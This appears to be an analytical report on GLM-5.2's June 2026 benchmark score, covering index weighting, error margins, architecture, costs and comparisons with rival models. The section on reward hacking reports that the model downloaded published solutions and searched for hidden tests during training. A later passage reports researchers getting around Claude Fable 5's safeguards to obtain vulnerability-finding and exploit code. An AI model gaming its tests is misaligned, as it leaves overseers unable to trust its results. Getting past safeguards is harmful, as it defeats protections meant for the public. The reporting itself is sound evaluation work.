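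The average cost per task covers very different kinds of work. A factual question in AA-Omniscience takes a single reply, while a GDPval-AA v2 task can run to 250 turns. A company that wants an agent to prepare reports will probably pay more per report than the average. The average also counts failed attempts the same as successful ones, so it is not the cost of a correct result.

Time per task covers only the time a model spends generating text, so it excludes the time an agent's commands and searches take to run. In June it ranged from 1.5 minutes for Grok 4.3 to 13.5 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

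### Limits of the design

Artificial Analysis describes the index as a mainly text-based test in English, and the company measures other languages, images and speech separately. The ranking may be different for a user who works in Chinese. The emphasis on text helped GLM-5.2, because its inability to read images did not lower its score on most of the tests.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies AI, criticised GDPval-AA v2 on the day version 4.1 came out. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), he objected that AI models were judging other AI models on public questions and that it was unclear how Artificial Analysis had established the human rating.

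The objection to AI judges has some merit. Systems-analysis.ru reports that OpenAI's automated grader for the same tasks agreed with human experts about 66% of the time. But human experts agreed with each other only about 71% of the time, so much of the disagreement comes from the tasks themselves. Artificial Analysis uses different judges, whose agreement with humans could be higher or lower.

Judges may favour work by models from their own family. Artificial Analysis hides the models' names and spreads the comparisons over three judges instead of one, which should reduce this bias but not remove it. The judges it has used since September come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the June panel came from the same companies, any favouritism would have helped GLM-5.2's American competitors. Judges may also reward appearance. In OpenAI's study, better formatting explained part of Claude Opus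 4.1's lead, the best model at the time. A preference for good formatting would probably hurt the score of a model that cannot see its own slides.

Mollick's question about the human experts' rating matters because GLM-5.2's is 524 points higher, which means that judges should prefer its work to theirs in about 95% of comparisons. Artificial Analysis does not explain in its methodology how it arrived at the human rating.

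A rough check against an older result suggests that the baseline is reasonable. According to VentureBeat, GPT-5.2 had a rating of 1442 on the first GDPval-AA scale in January, which corresponds to about 1190 on the new one and to an expected 75% against the experts. OpenAI had reported a similar figure from its own GDPval evaluation, in which GPT-5.2 beat or tied professionals on 70.9% of the tasks, though the two figures treat ties differently. GLM-5.2's 95% does not mean that it could replace these professionals, because each task requires one clearly specified product, with no chance to put questions to a client or revise a draft after feedback.

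Mollick's point about public questions applies to most of the index, since anyone could download the tasks for tests that make up 82% of its weight. The exceptions are AA-Omniscience, for which Artificial Analysis had published only 600 of the 6,000 questions, and CritPt, whose answers are withheld. GLM-5.2's results on these two tests are some evidence that it had not just memorised public material. It scored 21% on CritPt, up from GLM-5.1's 5%. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose by less than one percentage point, but that test measures stored facts, and GLM-5.2 is no larger than GLM-5.1. Artificial Analysis gave private tests such as AA-Briefcase a bigger role from September.

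The weights are a matter of judgement. Artificial Analysis says it wanted to emphasise agentic work, but it did not calculate from that aim that one test should count for 20% and another for 14%. The weights make little difference to GLM-5.2's own score, which would be 52 if all ten components counted equally. Different weights could still change the order of the models, because each has different strengths. The limits of 500 and 2500 in the rating conversion are also a matter of judgement. With an upper limit of 2000, GLM-5.2 would have scored about 54 or 55, and differences between models on GDPval-AA v2 would have counted for a third more.

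Artificial Analysis' estimated margin of error of less than ±1% covers only part of this uncertainty. The estimate comes from running some models through version 4.0 more than ten times, so it measures how much scores vary between repeated runs of the same model on the same tests, but not how much they would change with different tasks of the same kind. The error from the choice of tasks could be larger, especially for the agentic tests, which have few tasks and a lot of weight. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the difference between solving and failing a single task in all three attempts is 0.18 index points, so six such tasks are worth more than a full point.

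## June 2026: what Z.ai changed in GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.1, though it is no larger. Z.ai changed one part of the design, which reduced the computation needed to process long texts, but most of the improvement probably came from further training, especially on long coding tasks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to coding subscribers on 13 June and to the public on 16 June, and NVIDIA added it to its catalogue of hosted models on 2 July (NVIDIA, 2026).

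### A mixture of experts

GLM-5.2 passes each token through 78 layers. All but the first three each have 256 small networks called experts. For each token, the layer selects eight of these and adds one more that processes every token. This design, called a mixture of experts, uses only about 40 billion of the model's parameters on any one token, or about one in 19. The amount of computation is close to that of a much smaller model, but the server still has to keep all the experts in memory.

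Sources give GLM-5.2's total as either 744 or 753 billion parameters. Z.ai and Artificial Analysis use the lower number. The higher one comes from the released files, which contain 753,329,940,480 parameters according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. The difference is probably an extra layer that Z.ai uses only to speed up text generation. Based on the dimensions SemiAnalysis lists, this layer should have about 10 billion parameters. Z.ai first published the lower figure for GLM-5, and subtracting the layer from that model's total leaves almost exactly 744 billion.

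### Sparse attention and IndexShare

Attention is the part of each layer that lets a model use earlier text when it processes a token. In standard attention, the model compares every token with all the tokens before it, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

Since GLM-5, Z.ai has used DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which takes less computation. A small indexer scores all the earlier tokens and picks the 2,048 most relevant, about one in 500 at 1 million tokens. The main attention calculation uses only those. But each layer in GLM-5.1 had its own indexer, which still had to score every earlier token, so the indexers did most of the computation in very long texts.

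IndexShare, the new part of GLM-5.2's design, makes groups of four layers share one indexer. The first layer in a group selects the tokens, and the other three reuse its selection but calculate attention separately. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, cites an earlier study, IndexCache, to explain why this can work. IndexCache found that indexers in neighbouring layers had 70% to 100% of their selections in common, so most of their work was duplicated.

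The parameter counts show that Z.ai removed 57 indexers, so 57 of GLM-5.2's 78 layers no longer have their own indexer. GLM-5.1's files contain 753,864,139,008 parameters, according to SemiAnalysis, or about 534 million more than GLM-5.2's. One indexer has about 9.4 million parameters, and the difference is exactly the size of 57 of them.

According to Z.ai, IndexShare cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context of 1 million tokens. A rough calculation from the published dimensions supports this. With an indexer in every layer, scoring the earlier tokens would take about 670 billion operations for each new token, and the rest of the model would take about 90 billion. IndexShare removes three quarters of the scoring, which reduces the total from about 760 billion to about 260 billion. By the same calculation, the factor is only about 1.5 at 100,000 tokens, about the length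 of the material in an AA-LCR question.

Raschka points out that users should not expect the model to run 2.9 times as fast. The server also has to store and move intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, and IndexShare does not reduce this work in the same proportion. The IndexCache study removed three quarters of the indexers from a different model, with 30 billion parameters. At 200,000 tokens, that model processed input up to 1.82 times as fast and generated output up to 1.48 times as fast.

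Z.ai also improved the extra layer that speeds up text generation by drafting several tokens in advance. The main model checks these tokens together and keeps the ones it accepts. In Z.ai's tests, the average number of accepted tokens rose 20%, from 4.56 to 5.47.

Neither change is likely to have raised GLM-5.2's score directly. Sharing an indexer makes most layers reuse another layer's selection, which could slightly hurt quality, and drafting tokens affects only speed. But reducing the computation needed for long contexts makes it more practical to train a model on long tasks and to give it a context window of 1 million tokens instead of 200,000. Z.ai introduced IndexShare during an additional stage of training on sequences of 128,000 tokens, so that the remaining indexers could adapt to serving several layers.

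### Training on long tasks

Z.ai then used reinforcement learning to train GLM-5.2 on tasks such as deep research, debugging, deploying code, and making code run faster. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a grade, and has its parameters adjusted to make successful behaviour more likely.

Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and gets larger rewards for those that beat the average. Attempts at GLM-5.2's tasks were so long that Z.ai divided them into pieces, which were hard to average, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The company switched to Proximal Policy Optimization, in which a second model, called a critic, helps judge each attempt individually.

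Z.ai has not published a comparison that separates the effect of this training from that of the other changes, but its next model, GLM-5.3, provides some indirect evidence. GLM-5.3, announced in August, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of its improvement to later stages of training. Artificial Analysis scored it at 60, according to SemiAnalysis. These later stages alone can therefore add about as many points as GLM-5.2 gained over GLM-5.1.

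GLM-5.2 also reasons at greater length than GLM-5.1. Artificial Analysis measured about 65% more output tokens per task, and some of the 11 points may come from this. The effect on coding is probably small. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* describes a Z.ai chart in which the high effort setting nearly matches the coding performance of max with far fewer tokens. Z.ai also reports that GLM-5.2 does much better than GLM-5.1 at similar token counts. Longer reasoning could matter more for the index's difficult science questions, which the chart does not cover.

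### Reward hacking

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 often tried to cheat during reinforcement learning, more often than GLM-5.1 had. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets the reward without doing the work. Coding tasks are vulnerable because the grade usually depends only on whether the program passes a set of tests. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.2 downloaded existing solutions from the internet and searched its computer for the hidden tests. If such attempts earn a reward, the model learns to cheat instead of to program.

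Z.ai's countermeasure uses a rule-based filter to flag suspicious actions, then a language model to judge what each flagged action was meant to achieve. If the language model finds cheating, the system blocks that action and returns a dummy result, but lets the attempt continue. Z.ai found that stopping the whole attempt could make training unstable.

The blocking removes much of the reward for cheating, but the finished model may still attempt it. This matters for coding benchmarks because a model that finds a published solution can pass a test it could not have passed by itself. The model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, states that in its own evaluations Z.ai turned off internet access for two coding tests, DeepSWE and ProgramBench, and checked for cheating on a third, NL2Repo. GLM-5.2 still scored 28 points higher than GLM-5.1 on DeepSWE and 13 points higher on ProgramBench, so downloaded solutions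 cannot explain those gains.

Z.ai lists no such precaution for Terminal-Bench 2.1, the test that contributed most to GLM-5.2's index score, and Artificial Analysis does not describe one for its own runs. This makes the Terminal-Bench result less certain than a score from a test without tools, but it is not evidence that GLM-5.2 cheated. Other developers' models may have the same tendency.

### Where the 11 points came from

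The table multiplies GLM-5.2's gain on each component by that component's weight.

| Component | Gain over GLM-5.1 | Weight | Index points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16 percentage points | 16% | 2.6 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | About 240 rating points (estimate) | 20% | 2.4 |
| τ³-Banking | 15 percentage points | 14% | 2.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12 percentage points | 12% | 1.4 |
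| CritPt | 16 percentage points | 6% | 1.0 |
| SciCode | 7 percentage points | 8% | 0.6 |
| AA-LCR | 9 percentage points | 6% | 0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3 percentage points | 6% | 0.2 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 0.9 percentage points | 8% | 0.1 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 1.3 percentage points | 4% | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **About 11** |

The GDPval-AA v2 gain is an estimate because Artificial Analysis did not give GLM-5.1's rating on the new scale in its announcement. The table uses a rating of about 1285, which was converted from the old scale and is consistent with GLM-5.1's index score of 40. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rating could be about 80 points higher or lower. At 1285, GLM-5.1 would lose about 80% of comparisons with GLM-5.2.

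The three agentic tests make up half of the index but account for almost two thirds of the gain, about seven of the 11 points. This fits Z.ai's focus on long tasks with tools. CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam together added 2.4 points. Artificial Analysis emphasised scientific reasoning in its announcement, and GLM-5.2 gained 16 points on CritPt, as many as on Terminal-Bench, but CritPt has a weight of only 6% in the index.

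Those 2.4 points are still important evidence that the model improved. GLM-5.2 took both evaluations without tools, so it could not look up a solution or search for hidden tests.

### Z.ai's own results

Z.ai also published its own comparison with other models. The table shows part of it. The first six tests are about programming and AI research.

| Test | What the model does | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
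|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixes problems in existing software | 62.1 | 58.4 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| DeepSWE | Completes long software tasks | 46.2 | 18 | 58 | 70 |
| ProgramBench | Solves hard programming problems | 63.7 | 50.9 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| FrontierSWE | Works on projects that take hours or days | 74.4 | 30.5 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| PostTrainBench | Improves small AI models by training them | 34.3 | 20.1 | 37.2 | 28.4 |
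| SWE-Marathon | Builds compilers and does other very long tasks | 13.0 | 1.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| Tool-Decathlon | Combines many different tools | 48.2 | 40.7 | 59.9 | 55.6 |
| AIME 2026 | Solves competition mathematics problems | 99.2 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 |

GLM-5.2 generally improved most on longer tasks, gaining 44 points on FrontierSWE but less than four on SWE-bench Pro. Outside organisations ran FrontierSWE, PostTrainBench and SWE-Marathon, which makes those results more credible than a developer's own measurements. However, Z.ai's August comparison for GLM-5.3 listed different scores for GLM-5.2, 67.5 on FrontierSWE and 31.7 on PostTrainBench.

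Other open-weight models did better than GLM-5.2 on some tests in the comparison. MiniMax-M3 scored 93 on GPQA Diamond, against 91.2 for GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on Tool-Decathlon, with a score of 52.8.

Z.ai and Artificial Analysis report similar results on the tests they have in common. On Humanity's Last Exam, Z.ai reports 40.5 and Artificial Analysis 40%. Z.ai's GPQA Diamond score is about two points higher than Artificial Analysis' 89%. Their CritPt scores are 20.9 and 21%, but these may come from the same run, since only the test's developers can grade the answers. SemiAnalysis reports that an earlier version of the model card listed 16.7 for CritPt.

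### Why the Terminal-Bench scores differ

Z.ai reported a score of 81.0% for GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, three points above Artificial Analysis' 78%. Both used the Terminus 2 harness, but Z.ai allowed four hours per task and 500 rounds of planning and running commands, twice Artificial Analysis' usual limits.

The higher limits may have helped GLM-5.2 finish a few more tasks, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. Three points amount to fewer than three of the 89 tasks, and Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard gives margins of about ±2 points for individual results. Artificial Analysis also found no consistent effect from its limits. The difference is worth only about half a point in the index.

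Changing the harness can affect the score more. On the official leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with OpenAI's Codex CLI but 78.2% with Terminus 2. Z.ai likewise reported a higher score for GLM-5.2, 82.7, with Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness, and it removed the time limit for that run.

The "best reported harness" row of Z.ai's comparison is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 is better than Claude Opus 4.8 at command-line work. In that row, GLM-5.2 scores 82.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 78.9. But in the row for Terminus 2, Z.ai lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 85, which is higher than its supposed best. The 78.9 matches the official leaderboard's result for Claude Code, so Z.ai seems to have combined scores from different sources.

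Z.ai reports two Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for GLM-5.1, 63.5 on the model card and 62.0 on the project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. GLM-5.2's improvement is therefore 17.5 or 19 points by Z.ai's figures, and 16 by Artificial Analysis' measurements. All three gains are far larger than the margins of error, so GLM-5.2 clearly improved, though the exact amount is somewhat uncertain.

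## June 2026: the seven-point lead over other open-weight models

When Artificial Analysis announced GLM-5.2's score of 51, the next open-weight models were MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44 and Kimi K2.6 at 43. Rounding slightly exaggerates the seven-point lead. *Model Comparison*, a page from LLMBase, which sells access to many models, lists GLM-5.2 at 50.7 and MiniMax-M3 at 44.4, a difference of 6.3 points.

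### The three rivals

MiniMax-M3 is the smallest of the four models. It has 428 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them on each token, according to *Chinese Frontier Model Benchmarks (Jun 2026)* (2026). MiniMax published the model under its own licence. The company's licence for its previous model, M2.7, restricted commercial use.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the largest. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. GLM-5.2 (max)* lists it with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and an MIT licence. Those details are for DeepSeek's August update, but the June model was probably the same size. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active. Its modified MIT licence allows commercial use with some restrictions.

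GLM-5.2 therefore led with fewer than half of DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameters, and with a more permissive licence than Kimi K2.6.

### Where the lead over MiniMax-M3 came from

The table shows the difference on each component multiplied by that component's weight. Artificial Analysis did not give MiniMax-M3's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking in its announcement, so the table assigns the rest of the 6.3-point gap to these two tests combined.

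| Component | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax-M3 | Lead in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking | 78% and 27% | Not stated | About 3.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1524 | 1418 | 1.1 |
| CritPt | 21% | 4% | 1.0 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 25.1% | 15.0% | 0.8 |
| SciCode | 50.5% | 45.4% | 0.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 40.1% | 37.1% | 0.4 |
| AA-LCR | 71.3% | 74.0% | −0.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.5% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
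| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 71.9% | 83.9% | −0.5 |
| **Total** | **50.7** | **44.4** | **6.3** |

The three agentic tests accounted for almost three quarters of the lead. If the remainder is 3.5 points, GLM-5.2 must have scored about 12 percentage points higher on average on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking. The remainder could be closer to 3.9 points, because GLM-5.2's published component scores add up to 51.1, not 50.7.

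MiniMax-M3 did better on the three components that test long documents, graduate-level science and avoiding false answers. It gave fewer false answers because it often declined to answer. GLM-5.2 attempted about one and a half times as many AA-Omniscience questions, so it gave many more correct answers but also more wrong ones. Together, the two AA-Omniscience results gave GLM-5.2 an advantage of only 0.3 points.

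MiniMax-M3 also beat GLM-5.2 on IFBench, an instruction-following test that Artificial Analysis had just dropped from the index, by 82.9% to 73.3%. At a weight of 6%, that gap would have been worth about 0.6 points to MiniMax-M3. But GLM-5.2 did better on the other dropped test, τ²-Bench Telecom, with 99.1% to MiniMax-M3's score of about 88%. Artificial Analysis' choice of which tests to drop therefore doesn't explain the lead.

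MiniMax-M3 and Kimi K2.6 accept images, unlike GLM-5.2, and both scored about 80%, level with GPT-5.5, on MMMU-Pro, a visual reasoning test outside the index. GLM-5.2's lead on a text-based index is of little use to someone who works with photographs or scanned drawings.

### Where the lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 came from

The published scores for these two models are less complete. The table uses the ones that are available and groups the other components together.

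| Component | Lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lead over Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | Among the others | −0.6 |
| CritPt | 0.5 | Among the others |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.3 | Among the others |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.1 | Among the others |
| All other components | About 1.5 | About 5 |
| **Total** | **7** | **8** |

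The largest known part of GLM-5.2's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro came from declining to answer instead of hallucinating. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a hallucination rate of 94%, so it earned about 0.2 of the four points available for non-hallucination, while GLM-5.2 earned 2.9. If Artificial Analysis had left out this component and scaled up the other weights, the lead would have been about 4.5 points.

On professional work, DeepSeek V4 Pro has a rating of 1328, which implies that judges would prefer GLM-5.2's submission about 75% of the time. The three science results come from Z.ai's own comparison, which lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 12.9 on CritPt, 37.7 on Humanity's Last Exam and 90.1 on GPQA Diamond. GLM-5.2 scored higher on all three, but by only about one point on GPQA Diamond.

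The remaining 1.5 points or so come from five components that make up 52% of the index, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking. GLM-5.2 led on these by only about three percentage points on average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro may well have done better on one or two. The seven-point lead will probably not carry over in full for a user who mainly wants an agent for command-line work.

Kimi K2.6 was much weaker on professional work. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it 1190 on GDPval-AA v2 in July, which implies it would win only about one comparison in eight against GLM-5.2. This test accounts for more than three of the eight points between the models.

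But Kimi K2.6 probably knew more facts. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 39% for it and a score of 6 on the AA-Omniscience Index, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. If *a* is the share of correct answers, then

*a* − 0.39 × (1 − *a*) = 0.06,

which gives an accuracy of about 32%, compared with 25.1% for GLM-5.2. The same formula gives GLM-5.2 a score of 4, which matches the published figure. Kimi K2.6 has about a third more parameters than GLM-5.2, and larger models generally store more facts.

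### Could the lead be chance?

Every model would have scored somewhat differently on another set of similar tasks, and Artificial Analysis' margin of less than ±1% does not cover that variation. The estimate below is this report's own.

It treats each test as a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks. If a model scores *p* on *n* tasks, the standard error, or the typical distance between that score and the model's score on the whole pool, is at most

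√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks and GLM-5.2 scored 78%, so the standard error is 4.4 percentage points. At a weight of 16%, this comes to 0.70 index points.

| Component | Tasks | Standard error | In index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 4.4 percentage points | 0.70 |
| τ³-Banking | 97 | 4.5 percentage points | 0.63 |
| CritPt | 70 | 4.9 percentage points | 0.29 |
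| AA-LCR | 100 | 4.5 percentage points | 0.27 |
| SciCode | 288 | 2.9 percentage points | 0.24 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.2 percentage points | 0.13 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 | 1.1 percentage points | 0.13 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 220 | About 12 rating points | 0.12 |
| AA-Omniscience (two results) | 6,000 | Under 1 percentage point each | Under 0.05 each |
| **Combined** | | | **1.1** |

The GDPval-AA v2 row uses the confidence intervals from Artificial Analysis's November leaderboard. These may not fully account for error from the choice of tasks, so the true error could be larger. The last row is the square root of the sum of the squared individual errors. Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking contribute the most to it.

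If two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.1 × √2, or about 1.5 points, and the 95% margin is about ±3 points. GLM-5.2's lead over MiniMax-M3 is more than four times the standard error, even without rounding. Two equally good models would show such a gap by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

The real margin of error is probably smaller than ±3. All the models ran the same tests, so an unusually hard set of tasks would have lowered all their scores. Artificial Analysis also averages several attempts at each task on some of the tests, which removes part of the noise. The ±3 estimate treats SciCode's 288 steps as independent, although they belong to a much smaller number of research problems. Correcting for that would barely increase the total margin.

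The estimate leaves out errors that would remain even with more tasks, such as those caused by models having seen public test questions in training. It also takes the index's component weights as given. If all ten components counted equally, GLM-5.2 would still lead MiniMax-M3 by about five points, so the ranking of these two does not depend on Artificial Analysis' emphasis on agentic tasks.

By this estimate, two equally good models would score at least one point apart about half the time, or perhaps a third of the time if the shared tasks cancel much of the error. The one-point gap therefore doesn't establish that MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 44, were better than Kimi K2.6, at 43.

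### What the lead cost

GLM-5.2 was the most expensive of the four models to run, and it also produced the most text.

| Model | Index score | Output tokens per task | Price per million output tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 43,000 | $4.40 | $0.46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43 | 35,000 | $4.00 | $0.31 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 44 | 24,000 | $1.20 | $0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 37,000 | At most about $1.50 | $0.05 |

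The price for DeepSeek V4 Pro is an upper limit calculated from the other figures. If output tokens had cost more than $1.50 per million, the 37,000 it used would have cost more than the whole task. Artificial Analysis put the task's cost at $0.04 in its announcement of the new index version, and the difference is probably due to rounding.

The difference comes more from prices than from the amount of text. At MiniMax-M3's output price, GLM-5.2's 43,000 tokens would have cost about 5 cents instead of 19. If GLM-5.2 had written only as much as MiniMax-M3, its output would still have cost almost 11 cents at its own price. Prices also don't simply follow the computation required. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses more parameters per token than GLM-5.2, yet it cost about a ninth as much per task. Developers set their own prices, and some may accept lower margins than others.

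Z.ai charged about the same per token for GLM-5.2 as for GLM-5.1, but GLM-5.2 used more tokens. This raised the cost per task by 84%, from $0.25 with GLM-5.1 to $0.46 with GLM-5.2.

Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* called the model "particularly expensive" compared with other large open-weight models, whose output cost $1.25 per million tokens on average. The full index run cost $867.88, or about 9 cents for each of its roughly 9,200 tasks. The published figure is 46 cents per task because Artificial Analysis calculates the cost per task for each test separately, then averages the results using the index weights. A simple average over all tasks would mostly reflect the 6,000 short factual questions in AA-Omniscience and hide the cost of agentic work.

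GLM-5.2's speed partly offset its wordiness. Z.ai's service produced about 112 tokens per second, while *Model Comparison* lists 57 for MiniMax-M3. At those speeds, GLM-5.2 takes about 6.4 minutes to generate the text for an average task and MiniMax-M3 takes about seven, even though GLM-5.2 generates almost twice as much.

Artificial Analysis also placed GLM-5.2 on the "Pareto frontier" of score against cost per task. A model is on this frontier if no other model scores at least as high for less money. GLM-5.2 was the most expensive of the four but qualified because none of the cheaper models reached 51. Kimi K2.6 did not qualify because MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored higher and cost less.

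A model can be on the frontier without being good value for every buyer. GLM-5.2 scored seven index points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro and cost about 41 cents more per task, or $410 per thousand tasks. That may be a bargain if a failed task wastes an hour of an employee's time, but not for simple work that both models do reliably. These figures assume Z.ai's own prices, and other hosts may charge less.

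## June 2026: the distance to the leading US models

In mid-June, three American models scored higher than GLM-5.2 on version 4.1 of the index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 60 points, Claude Opus 4.8 had 56, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 55 at its xhigh reasoning setting. GLM-5.2 came next with 51, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 46. In early June only two labs had a model above 50, and GLM-5.2 made Z.ai the third. By 17 July six labs had one, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), after releases that included GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1.

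GLM-5.2 scored nine points below the best model, which Anthropic's customers could not use when the score came out. It scored five points below Claude Opus 4.8, the best model on sale. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance, since the 95% margin for a difference between two models is roughly ±3 points. The one-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is well within that margin.

### Third, fourth or fifth

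GLM-5.2 ranks fourth if each of these models counts once and Claude Fable 5 is included. Artificial Analysis kept Fable 5 in its ranking but noted that it was unavailable. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* left Fable 5 out and ranked GLM-5.2 third among available models.

GLM-5.2 could rank lower because Artificial Analysis lists different settings of a model as separate entries. If GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 still scored above 51 at a lower reasoning effort, GLM-5.2 would drop a place for each such entry. It could also rank below older models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 both scored about 57 on version 4.0 of the index, and either might have stayed just above 51 on version 4.1.

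In July, The Decoder reported that GLM-5.2 was fifth on Artificial Analysis' index for engineering work, which is separate from the Intelligence Index. It scored 53 there, two points behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, a newer Anthropic model. GLM-5.2's page on the Artificial Analysis website listed it as number 1 of 92 because the page compared it only with open-weight models of more than 150 billion parameters.

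### Why Claude Fable 5 was unavailable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and had to withdraw it three days later. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that the US Commerce Department had used national security export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected cybersecurity partners could use.

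The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and took effect immediately. It applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models remained available.

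The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. This account comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in playing down the problem.

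The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, with a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the best model on sale therefore stayed at five points for about two weeks after GLM-5.2's release, then returned to nine on 1 July.

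### What Claude Fable 5's score measures

Opus 4.8 contributed to Fable 5's score of 60. Anthropic's filters screen requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some other subjects, and can pass flagged ones to the older model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its launch, Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions.

This blend is a fair measure for people who use Anthropic's own apps, where the switch happens automatically. Customers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal unless they turn on the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI measured 93.2% for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond with the fallback, but 55.6% when it counted refusals as wrong answers. The same drop on GPQA Diamond would lower Fable 5's Intelligence Index score by about 2.3 points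 and reduce its lead over GLM-5.2 to less than seven.

GPT-5.5 did better than Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long agentic tasks. It passed 24.0%, while Fable 5 passed 22.0% with the fallback. The version of Fable 5 that returned in July may differ slightly from the one Artificial Analysis tested, because the new filter flags more harmless coding requests and sends them to Opus 4.8.

### Where GLM-5.2 trailed

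Artificial Analysis published only some of the US models' component scores in its announcements. The table converts the available differences into index points and groups the remaining components.

| Component | Claude Fable 5's lead | Claude Opus 4.8's lead | GPT-5.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.5 | About 0.7 | Among the others |
| AA-Omniscience (two results) | About 2 | Among the others | Among the others |
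| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Among the others | About 0.6 | About 0 |
| CritPt | Among the others | Among the others | 0.4 |
| All other components | About 2.6 | About 2.6 | About 3.5 |
| **Total** | **9** | **5** | **4** |

The Terminal-Bench figures are the least certain. The table's figure for Opus 4.8 comes from Z.ai's comparison, which lists 85 for Opus 4.8 and 81 for GLM-5.2, both run with the same harness. The figure for GPT-5.5 is the 78.2% on the test's official leaderboard, level with the 78% that Artificial Analysis measured for GLM-5.2.

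Professional work accounts for the largest known part of GLM-5.2's gap to Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was rated 1818 on GDPval-AA v2, 294 points above GLM-5.2, so judges should prefer its work in about 84% of comparisons between the two. Opus 4.8, rated 1638, should win about 66% of its comparisons with GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 had nearly the same rating as GLM-5.2.

Results are similar on AA-Briefcase, a newer Artificial Analysis test in which models produce business documents. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists Fable 5 at 1587, Opus 4.8 at 1356 and GLM-5.2 third overall at 1266, ahead of GPT-5.5. AA-Briefcase is private, so GLM-5.2's strong result on professional work probably does not come from having seen the public GDPval tasks in training.

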